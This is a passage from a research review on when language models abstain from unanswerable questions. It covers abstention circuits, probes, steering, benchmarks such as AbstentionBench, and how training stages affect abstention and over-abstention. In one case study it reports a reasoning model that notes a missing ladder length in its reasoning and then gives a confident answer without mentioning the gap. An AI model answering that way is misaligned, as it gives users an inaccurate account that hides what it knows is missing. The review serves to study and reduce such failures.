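Under the ordinary prompt, the probe did far better than the responses. Telling Flan-T5 what to do if a question was unanswerable closed nearly all of the gap, so much of it arose because the ordinary prompt didn't offer the option of abstaining. OPT-IML on MuSiQue was an exception, where responses with the hint scored 54.1 and the probe scored 75.5. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 8.3 points on average. The probe's result on Natural Questions is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of those test questions are unanswerable.

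To test whether the signal affects responses, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from Flan-UL2. They changed the hidden state at the first token as little as possible, but enough that no weighted sum could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, F1 for unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model seems to use the signal. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so some of the drop in F1 may be general damage. Erasing an unrelated feature would have helped separate the two effects.

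### The margin between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using 1,000 items each from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ. The unanswerable MuSiQue items lack a supporting passage. KUQ has no documents, and its unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as unsolved research problems.

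Just before a model starts to write, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that begin abstentions, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and counted all others as beginning an answer. They defined the margin as:

Δ = highest score of any answer-starting token − highest score of any abstention-starting token

Suppose a model has read the library notice and someone asks it how long the film is. If its best answer-starting token is "Ninety", with a score of 14.0, and its best abstention-starting token is "Unknown", with 12.5, then Δ is 1.5 and the model answers. The sign of Δ matched the full response 97.6% of the time. A response that begins "The notice doesn't say" would count as an answer, because "The" is not on the list of abstention-starting tokens. Adding words like "The" to the list, and checking what followed them, barely changed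 the later results.

The margin can be split up because of how these models work. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the information at one position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates the token scores. The margin is therefore also a sum:

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

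Each *v* is the contribution of one head or MLP, and κ is the sum of the few terms that belong to none of them. In the library example, an early MLP might contribute +3.0, a later head −1.0 and a later MLP −0.5, for a total of 1.5 if κ is zero. The split treats a final rescaling step as fixed. It also counts only what a component adds directly and ignores its effect on later components.

Nguyen and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, it averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions.

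The models made the opposite mistake just as often, since the margin favoured abstention on 29% of answerable items. Which mistake was more common depended on the dataset. On SQuAD 2.0 the models gave unsupported answers to 39% of unanswerable questions and abstained on 22% of answerable ones, while on MuSiQue the rates were 10% and 42%. A general bias towards answering can't explain both results.

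### Finding the components that matter

To find the components behind the decision, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each of 72 to 87 candidate heads and MLPs per model. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only the gates:

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
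2. Starting from that result, they continued training with an added pressure that pushed every gate towards 1. A component whose gate stayed closed anyway counts as an abstention component.
3. They went back to the result of step 1 and continued with the opposite pressure. A component whose gate stayed open counts as a commitment component, which is their name for one that promotes answering.
4. They discarded components that followed the pressure both times, and kept those with the same role in at least eight of ten runs.

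The remaining components made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. Nguyen and colleagues call them the commit-abstain circuit. A margin computed from only the circuit's contributions and κ had the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases.

They attribute unsupported answers to commitment components that build up a preference for answering in the earlier layers, and abstention components that correct it too late and too weakly. In the first 70% of the layers, there were on average 2.5 commitment components for every abstention component, although the ratio was below 1.5 in half of the models. The running total of the margin, which is more direct evidence, favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer wrongly or abstain correctly. It then dropped sharply in the correct abstentions but kept rising for a while in the wrong answers.

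The names "abstention component" and "commitment component" are less well justified. A gate responds to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, whichever way the component pushes. In an example from the paper, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes towards answering, but it counts as an abstention component because training closes its gate. By the same rule, a component that does nothing on answerable questions and pushes towards abstention on unanswerable ones would count as a commitment component, although this is what a useful correction would do.

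This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after removing random components. Removing the abstention components switched 17.1% of decisions to answering and 7.8% to abstaining, but Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for the whole imbalance. In the other eight models, about 9% switched each way.

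The components match their names better when strengthened than when removed. Multiplying the abstention components' outputs by up to three reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% and raised over-abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment components had the opposite effect.

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying commitment components almost eliminated over-abstention, but amplifying abstention components left many unsupported answers. They take this as a sign that the corrective signal is inherently too weak. The remaining answers may also have another cause. At such strengths, one component overwhelms the rest of the hidden state, and the model may produce gibberish. Gibberish would usually count as an answer, because all but 17 tokens count as starting one.

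One of the paper's case studies doesn't fit the account of a late and weak correction. The passage says Labour lost 16 seats in a Scottish election, "with many of their key figures not returned to parliament". The question asks many of whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B had a margin of +1.38 and replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The 20 largest contributions from its circuit add up to −5.22, a strong preference for abstaining, so everything else must have added about 6.6 towards answering. The other circuit components were too small to supply all of that, so a large part came from outside the circuit. Whether the reply counts as an unsupported answer is also debatable, since it mostly corrects the question's premise.

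### How much a different threshold would achieve

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. On the test half of the data, it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Over-abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%.

The comparison favours the classifier, because its threshold was tuned on held-out data while the margin's threshold was kept at zero. On MuSiQue, for example, Llama 8B abstained on 98% of the unanswerable questions but also on 74% of the answerable ones, so the margin made the right decision only 62% of the time, even though its AUROC was 0.875. Abstaining only when the margin was well below zero would have corrected many of these errors.

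The AUROC allows a rough estimate of what such a shift could achieve. If the margins of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and half the questions are unanswerable, the best threshold has an accuracy of:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*) / √2)

Here *A* is the AUROC and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For Llama 8B on MuSiQue, the formula gives 79%, about the same as the classifier's 78.6%. On average across the ten models, shifting the threshold would gain about 4 points on MuSiQue, 2 on SQuAD 2.0 and less than half a point on KUQ, while the classifier gained 7.0, 8.0 and 21.6. So shifting the threshold might provide about half of the classifier's gain on MuSiQue, a quarter on SQuAD 2.0 and almost none on KUQ.

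The rest seems to come from information that is lost when everything is added into one number, the margin. A classifier trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, no better than the margin. Logistic regression on the circuit's contributions gained 10.6 of the 12.2 points, so a very simple method can recover most of the information.

For questions about documents, however, the classifier did little to prevent unsupported answers. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply these error rates, averaged over the ten models:

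| | Unsupported answers: margin | Unsupported answers: classifier | Over-abstention: margin | Over-abstention: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ (no document) | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

On SQuAD 2.0, nearly all of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, and on MuSiQue, unsupported answers more than doubled. A stricter threshold for the classifier would reduce unsupported answers, but would also leave more answerable questions unanswered. The classifier's average AUROC is higher than the margin's (0.864 compared with 0.782), so it could probably reduce both kinds of error at once, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

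### Whether a readable signal amounts to knowing

Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported answers as a failure of control, not of knowledge. They prove that if a margin has an AUROC above 0.5, the model's internal state carries information about answerability. This is weak evidence that these models know the answer is missing when they give one. The passage and the question together determine whether the question is answerable, so any internal state that preserved the text would carry the same information. Stronger evidence is that a weighted sum fitted to a few hundred examples can extract it.

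Even then, a probe might rely on surface cues. Asai and Choi's classifier correctly judged whether 63% of SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable from their wording alone, without the passage. One check is whether a signal found on one dataset works on another. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) ran this test in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets. They compared a trained probe with a single direction, which they found by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. A question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

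The probe did slightly better than the direction on the dataset it came from. On other datasets, its recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2%, while the direction's fell by only 7.4%. When Lavi and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset, the direction performed almost as well as one derived from that dataset. The direction seems to capture something general, although the right threshold still depends on the data, as it did for the SQuAD readers of 2018. Of 100 misclassified questions the researchers checked by hand, 26 were mislabeled in the data.

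In Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of hidden states, the unanswerable questions that a model answered fall between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones on which it abstained. These hidden states seem to hold mixed evidence about whether the question can be answered, rather than a clear signal that failed to affect the output. The SQuAD 2.0 results from the circuit support this reading, since a classifier trained specifically to detect the signal still labelled 39% of the unanswerable questions as answerable. Both findings suggest that models often register that something is wrong, but that the signal is weakest on the unanswerable questions they answer.

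### Reasoning models that notice and carry on

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they sometimes state their doubts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models maths problems that lacked a necessary condition or were otherwise unsolvable. One problem uses an operation ⊗ without defining it. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if the information was insufficient. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did so on 16.9% of the unsolvable problems, and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 54.2%.

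When the models failed, they either invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or reasoned until they ran out of space. On the ⊗ problem, one model wrote that the information might be insufficient, then guessed at properties of the operation.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it correctly abstained at one of these points. The models could also often explain why a problem was unsolvable, but only after being asked in a way that revealed it was. A probe on their internal states gives better evidence because it works without that hint. By the end of the reasoning, the probe usually classified more than 80% of problems correctly.

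Liu and colleagues used this probe to monitor the models as they worked. When it indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, they cut the reasoning short and inserted an instruction that told the model not to guess and to say "I don't know" if anything was undefined. Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.1 and 1.5 points. Both parts mattered. Cutting the reasoning short without the instruction raised the share of invented answers from 16.6% to 30.3% for Qwen3-8B.

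### Steering and decoding

Another approach is to change the hidden state directly. In activation steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the hidden state *h* while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

A positive α should make the model abstain more, and a negative one less. When Lavi and colleagues set α to 2, abstention rose to 96.8% on unanswerable questions, but also to 95.2% on answerable ones. At −2, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. At full strength, steering made the models abstain on nearly all questions or answer most of them, but didn't help them tell the two kinds apart.

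Lim and colleagues found the same with a direction that combined three kinds of unanswerable question: SQuAD 2.0 questions, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. Adding it made three models abstain on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting it reduced abstention on unanswerable questions from 100% to between 1% and 41%.

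A steered model can even contradict the document. According to one passage, a network called vBNS installed one of the first OC-48c links in February 1999. Llama 3.1 8B, steered with the direction from SQuAD 2.0, answered that the text had no information about vBNS installing any such links in 1999. Steering is therefore useful mainly when a separate method, such as Liu and colleagues' probe, determines when to apply it.

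Decoding methods change how the model chooses its words without changing its hidden state. Slobodkin and colleagues tried a simple one, in which Flan-UL2 kept its three most probable responses to each SQuAD 2.0 question and abstained if any of them was an abstention. F1 for unanswerable questions rose from 50.1 to 65.4, while exact match on answerable questions stayed at 87.1. An abstention was often among the model's top candidates even when it was not the first choice.

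Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, developed a more elaborate method called contrastive decoding with abstention. At each step, the model scores the next token under three prompts: the question alone, the question with the document, and both with an instruction to abstain if necessary. The method then mixes the three sets of scores:

*d* = *w*ₚ*d*ₚ + *w*꜀*d*꜀ + (1 − *w*ₚ − *w*꜀)*d*ₐ

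The weight *w*ₚ is meant to reflect how much the model's memory helps with the question, and *w*꜀ how much the document helps. Kim and colleagues estimate both by comparing the model's uncertainty about the next token with its uncertainty when placeholders replace the question and document. If neither source helps, both weights are small and the abstention prompt gets most of the weight. With weights of 0.1 and 0.2, for instance, it would get 0.7.

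Kim and colleagues tested the method on four models from 2023 and 2024. Compared with the abstention prompt alone, it raised Llama 3 8B's F1 on Natural Questions from 52.1 to 55.5 for abstention and from 60.2 to 72.1 for answering. With Llama 2 13B, abstention F1 hardly changed (46.6 and 47.1). A quarter of the questions were unanswerable, so abstaining every time would have given an abstention F1 of 40. The method therefore mostly kept models from abstaining when they should have answered, and it took about twice the usual computation. It also follows the helpfulness standard, since they count a question as unanswerable only if neither the document nor the model's memory has the answer.

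## The Tülu 3 checkpoints and abstention after each training stage

Probes, steering and decoding methods all start from a finished model. To find out which training stages make a model more or less likely to abstain, researchers need copies from before and after each stage. Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench, their collection of 20 datasets, to make this comparison on Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage.

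### Six reasons to abstain

AbstentionBench sorts its unanswerable questions into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | The current audience score of a television series |
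| Subjective | The answer depends on opinion | Who the most innovative living inventor is |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament |
| Underspecified context | The supplied text lacks a necessary detail | What a university holds every February, when the passage mentions only January, May and summer events |

Documents that lack the answer fall under the "underspecified context" scenario. It contains 12 of the 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER, a set of questions about computer science papers. Most of the others in the scenario have no document in the usual sense. Some are maths problems with everything before the final question deleted, and one consists of medical questions without the patient's details. A score for the whole scenario is therefore only a rough guide to how a model handles documents.

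Results differ widely within the scenario. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, includes a copy of the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. In a run of that copy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an abstention recall of 76% on SQuAD 2.0, 83% on MuSiQue and 71% on QASPER, but only 37% on the medical questions. The run used at most 100 questions per dataset, so each figure could easily be off by ten points.

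Kirichenko and colleagues report that AbstentionBench has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. That count probably includes answerable questions too, since the Inspect Evals copy has 39,558 questions, counting both kinds.

### What the Tülu 3 developers released

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how they turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models. A base model has only been through pretraining. They then trained it in three stages:

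1. Supervised fine-tuning used 939,344 prompts.
2. Preference tuning used a method called direct preference optimisation.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards used maths problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

The Tülu 3 release includes the model after each stage, along with the training data and code. Anyone can measure what changed during a stage and look up what data the model was trained on in that stage. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so comparing the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning shows its effect on a model that had already been through the first two stages, not on a base model.

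### Recall after each stage

The appendix of the AbstentionBench paper gives averages over all the datasets. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers to questions that have a reference answer.

| | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
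| After preference tuning | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference tuning raised average recall by ten points at both sizes. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by eight points in the larger model but hardly changed it in the smaller one, where a sharp drop on underspecified context offset gains in most other scenarios. After all three stages, the smaller model's recall on underspecified context was still below the base model's. Kirichenko and colleagues show the size of this drop only in a chart. They report a consistent pattern at 70B.

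The drop might partly come from Kirichenko and colleagues' automatic judge mislabelling base-model responses. A base model often continues a prompt instead of replying to it. If the judge counted some of those continuations as abstentions, the base model's measured recall would be too high and the later drop would look too large. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but all the labelled responses came from two chat models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Checking a few hundred base-model responses by hand would show whether the judge mislabelled them.

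Reinforcement learning lowered recall by two points for the 8B model and one point for the 70B model. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation and suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers changes how the model treats uncertain ones. Recall fell at both sizes, but the drops are small compared with the judge's error rate, and each comes from a single training run. Recall might also have fallen because reinforcement learning changed only the wording of abstentions and the judge caught fewer of them.

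The gains from the earlier stages may come partly from training on questions similar to those in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues note that Tülu's training data include the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and that AbstentionBench includes CoCoNot test questions. Lambert and colleagues' account suggests a second overlap, because their preference data include UltraFeedback, which draws partly on FalseQA, another AbstentionBench dataset. UltraFeedback was not part of the supervised fine-tuning data, so these false-premise questions entered training at the stage where average recall rose most. Lambert and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with their own tests, but they could not check for overlap with AbstentionBench, which did not yet exist.

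*Stick to What You Know* (2026) also found more refusals after preference tuning in OLMo 3 7B, another open model with released training stages. The number of supported factual claims rose at the same stage, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of claims that were supported. This test measures what a model recalls without a document, so it can't confirm or contradict the drop on underspecified context.

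### An explanation nobody has tested

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that recall fell on underspecified context because the fine-tuning data contain few prompts with missing context. They propose adding more such prompts but did not test this.

The list of training data makes this plausible. About 36% of the fine-tuning prompts are maths problems, mostly from sources meant to supply problems together with their solutions. CoCoNot, the most obvious source of examples of abstention, accounts for 10,983 prompts, or 1.2%. Judging by the parts included in AbstentionBench, it covers false premises, unknowable facts and unsupported requests, but not documents that lack a fact. Questions about texts could come from FLAN v2, a compilation of older language tasks (89,982 prompts), and SciRIFF, which covers scientific papers (10,000 prompts). The list gives only the number of prompts from each source,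 so it doesn't show how many are unanswerable.

Other explanations fit the same result. The model may have learned from hundreds of thousands of solvable problems that every problem has a solution. If so, a few thousand incomplete ones might not change much. The drop could also come mainly from the scenario's many maths problems, which would make it weak evidence about how the model handles documents.

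The released data and code make a direct test possible. Researchers could train Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the fine-tuning data, each with the same number of prompts:

1. The original mix.
2. The mix with 10,000 prompts replaced by questions whose documents lack the answer, each paired with a response that states what is missing.
3. The mix with the same 10,000 prompts replaced by the same questions, but with documents that contain the answer.

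If missing-context prompts are what the original data lack, recall on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER should rise in the second version but not in the third. If it rises equally in both, more training on documents was enough. The added questions would have to come from datasets other than these three, or the test would measure familiarity with them. The test should also measure over-abstention, which too many negative examples can cause, as in *FinRAG-12B*.

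A fourth version with incomplete maths problems would show whether training on one kind of missing information helps a model detect another. Running the two later stages unchanged on all four versions would show whether any gain lasts through them. Each version would need several training runs, because the changes after reinforcement learning were only one or two points. Existing experiments alter fine-tuning data directly, but they use other models and designs.

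Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows that post-training doesn't have to leave a small model with low recall. It comes from the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, through repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Its average recall is 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu model. At 70B, the two model families are about level, at 64% and 66%.

### Reasoning models and the models behind them

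The small drop after reinforcement learning led Kirichenko and colleagues to compare two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct.

| | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
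| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of 24%. The figures in its appendix imply drops of 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% appears to be in percentage points. The models lost about 30% and 39% of their initial recall. Abstention also worsened on maths and science questions, which reasoning training is meant to help models answer.

One of the maths problems is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is three metres above the ground. Kirichenko and colleagues had deleted some of the information in the original problem. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing and that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried several lengths, tested which of the four answer choices might fit, and answered 6√2 metres per second without mentioning the missing length.

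Such doubts were common in the reasoning traces. When the judge read the traces as well as the final answers, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to stop and question itself. So these models also express doubt about answerable questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model often acknowledged uncertainty but rarely abstained. But the paper's test questions had answers, so answering was often the right choice. Liu and colleagues' probe is better evidence that reasoning models detect missing information, because it separated solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

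The comparison has two weaknesses. Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that a stronger model had written, not through reinforcement learning, so their results can't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop in Tülu. Kirichenko and colleagues also limited the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and then added "Final Answer:" to make s1.1 respond. The ordinary Qwen model did not receive that cue, which may have favoured a definite answer.

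A 2026 replication, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues), avoided the cue and covered more models. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3.1, Falcon, Phi-4 and DeepSeek families. The researchers took 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school maths problems with one quantity removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

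Overall, the ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, a result that came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions did better at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. But their main statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining, which also widens if a model only gets better at answering.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked people to judge 24 of the questions. The 83 participants in the final analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions, although they usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward models for stopping once they had identified the missing information. The training data were about 60% unanswerable,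 and abstention improved by 14.7% on average. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise or lower abstention, depending on the questions and the reward.

### More time to think

If reasoning training lowers abstention, a longer chain of reasoning might lower it further. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 after at most 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy rose with the token limit. Abstention recall stayed about level on incomplete school maths problems and fell on UMWP, a second set of unanswerable maths problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on two harder datasets. On the two easier ones, it usually stopped on its own before 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference.

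OpenAI's o1, which lets users set "reasoning effort" to low, medium or high, gave mixed results. On graduate-level science questions, recall was 63%, 78% and 60% at the three settings. On school maths it stayed at 95% to 96%, and on harder maths it fell from 71% to 68%. OpenAI does not disclose how the setting changes the system. Over all the datasets, o1's recall was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69% and far above that of the other two reasoning models, so a model can reason at length and still abstain about as often as an ordinary one.

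Thakur and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking more cleanly by testing 13 models whose thinking users can switch on and off. When the models could not search, thinking significantly lowered abstention on the Minecraft questions in eight of the 13, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. When the models could read retrieved passages, which is closer to answering from a document, the effect varied by model.

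When the model stopped abstaining, it usually denied that the item in the question existed. This finding therefore depends on the strict rule in *DeclineCraft*, which counts such denials as failures. AbstentionBench's judge accepts responses that challenge the premise, so it might score these denials differently.

### Asking for abstention in the system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one telling models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or made a false assumption. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. They doubt that it helps models understand uncertainty better, but it may be the easiest improvement for someone deploying a model. A similar hint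 had already helped Flan-T5 in Slobodkin and colleagues' tests.

The models' initial rate of over-abstention is less certain. Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets. In the Inspect Evals run, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had almost the same recall as in the paper (65.7%), but its precision was 54.2%. If half the questions in that run were unanswerable, the model must also have abstained on about 55% of the answerable ones. The cause of this difference is unclear, so a developer who adds such a prompt should also measure abstention on answerable questions.

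### Larger and newer models

Size made almost no difference among Meta's chat models. Average recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 at 8B, 64% at 70B and 68% at 405B. The finished 70B Tülu model, however, had a recall 15 points above the 8B version's after much the same training. Size may therefore help only under some training recipes.

Tests from 2026 show little evidence that newer models abstain better. In *DeclineCraft*, larger models answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60), but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining. The result for newer models also depends on the strict rule, because several recent Qwen models often denied that new items existed.

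*AgentAbstain* reports a similar result for models that carry out tasks. Each task has two versions, one the model should complete and one it should abstain from. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models' ability to abstain was largely independent of their ability to do the tasks.

Training a model to abstain can matter more than its size. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model with rewards for abstaining and compared it with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on six parts of AbstentionBench. On questions with unknown answers, the 8B model had higher abstention precision and a higher F1 than all three. The larger models still had better factual knowledge, most clearly on questions about recent events. None of the six parts tests whether a model notices that a document lacks the answer.

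## Fine-tuning on ordinary question answering, and on "I don't know"

Researchers have changed the fine-tuning data of other models and measured the effect on abstention, but nobody has yet rerun Tülu 3's fine-tuning with more unanswerable questions. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) taught three chat models to recognise when a passage lacks the answer, then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions whose passages all contained the answer. After the second step, all three models abstained less often than they had before either step.

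### Three hundred ordinary questions

The test questions came from ASQA, a dataset that splits ambiguous questions into precise ones, each with its own passage. One passage might cover the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 and another the theory of 1905. Li and colleagues swapped passages between questions split from the same original, so each question had a passage on the right subject but with the wrong date or object. Their test has 3,320 of these unanswerable questions and 3,320 answerable ones. In the prompt, they instructed the models to use only the passage and to write "Not Provided" if it was not sufficient.

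Training had two stages. In the first, the models read 1,292 ASQA items, half of them with an insufficient passage, and had to reply only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". In the second, they answered 300 questions from HotpotQA. The last row of the table gives the result of a modified second stage.

| Correct answers / abstention recall | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.3% / 58.3% | 85.1% / 63.0% | 86.1% / 74.1% |
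| After the first stage | 52.4% / 84.4% | 77.5% / 75.8% | 76.1% / 86.2% |
| Then ordinary HotpotQA questions | 77.0% / 20.9% | 87.1% / 52.4% | 91.3% / 20.8% |
| Then HotpotQA with extra instructions | 79.7% / 93.0% | 87.3% / 75.3% | 87.6% / 81.2% |

(The 74.1% for the original Gemma may be a misprint, because the combined score beside it in the paper implies 64.1%.)

The first stage made the models abstain more and answer less. Training on the ordinary questions reversed both effects, and it pushed abstention far below its starting point for Llama 2 and Gemma. In a Llama 2 that had skipped the first stage, abstention recall stayed at 58.3% after training on the same 300 questions. But the Mistral model in the Google study stopped abstaining after fine-tuning on 2,000 questions, many of which probably had unsupported answers. Training only on answerable questions therefore does not always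 remove abstention. The effect seems to depend on the number of questions, whether their answers are supported, and what the model learned before.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction to write "Not Provided" never changed the correct response during training, because every HotpotQA passage in their training set was meant to be sufficient. A model could therefore ignore the instruction without penalty. They also found that the tuned Llama 2 still scored 66.7% when tested only on recognizing insufficient passages. It had kept some of this ability but stopped using it when answering. Similarly, probes find signals of a missing answer in models that answer anyway.

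This doesn't explain why the Llama 2 that skipped the first stage lost nothing, since it was given the same idle instruction. Li and colleagues think the first stage itself makes a model less responsive to such instructions. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the model learned to express doubt with the word "Insufficient" under a prompt that required nothing else, and easily lost this habit once it had to write answers.

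Their remedy keeps the 300 answerable questions but adds instructions that do change the response, such as a length limit or a required tense. They chose 28 of these instructions from GPT-4's suggestions. They then had GPT-4 answer the questions and revise its answers until they followed every instruction, and trained the smaller models on the record of this process. This is meant to teach a model to follow the instruction about missing information along with all the others. It raised Llama 2's abstention recall to 93.0%. For Mistral and Gemma, it mainly preserved the gain from the first stage while restoring correct answers.

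The 93.0% may overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues built the first-stage training items and the test from the same dataset in much the same way. They also didn't test the added instructions separately from GPT-4's checking, so either could explain the result. On answerable questions, Llama 2's wrong answers fell from 8.5% to 1.4%, but its abstentions rose from 12.2% to 18.9%.

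### Taking the unanswerable items out

A more direct experiment is to remove the unanswerable items from a training set and train again. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Listen, Think, and Understand* with LTU, a model that answers questions about sound recordings. LTU joins an audio network to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already been trained for chat. Its training set includes 3.7 million open-ended question-answer pairs generated by GPT-3.5. In about 6.5% of these, the information available to GPT-3.5 did not settle the question, and the answer begins "it cannot be determined from the audio". These unanswerable pairs make up about 4% of the whole training set.

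LTU declined 69.3% of unanswerable test questions when trained with these items and 51.9% when trained without them. Its average score on sound classification hardly changed (50.3 and 50.0).

The experiment shows that a small share of negative examples can matter even among millions of others. It also suggests that abstention can have more than one source, since LTU still declined half of the questions when trained without negative examples. The underlying language model may already have tended to decline such questions, because Gong and colleagues left its original parameters unchanged and trained only small additions.

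The result is weaker evidence about documents, because a recording of a bell contains no words that a model could copy as a wrong answer, whereas a passage about the wrong film contains a running time. The labels are also less certain than they would be for text. GPT-3.5 worked only from written descriptions of the recordings, and Gong and colleagues point out that a question could be unanswerable from the description but answerable from the sound. Some of the answers that replaced refusals may therefore have been correct. GPT also wrote the test questions, so LTU could have learned to recognise the kind of question GPT tends to leave unanswered. The paper gives no refusal rate for answerable open-ended questions, so the extra refusals could reflect a general tendency to refuse.

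### Where the "I don't know" labels come from

Anyone adding negative examples has to decide which questions to answer with "I don't know". That choice determines whether the model learns to abstain when it doesn't remember the answer or when a document doesn't contain it.

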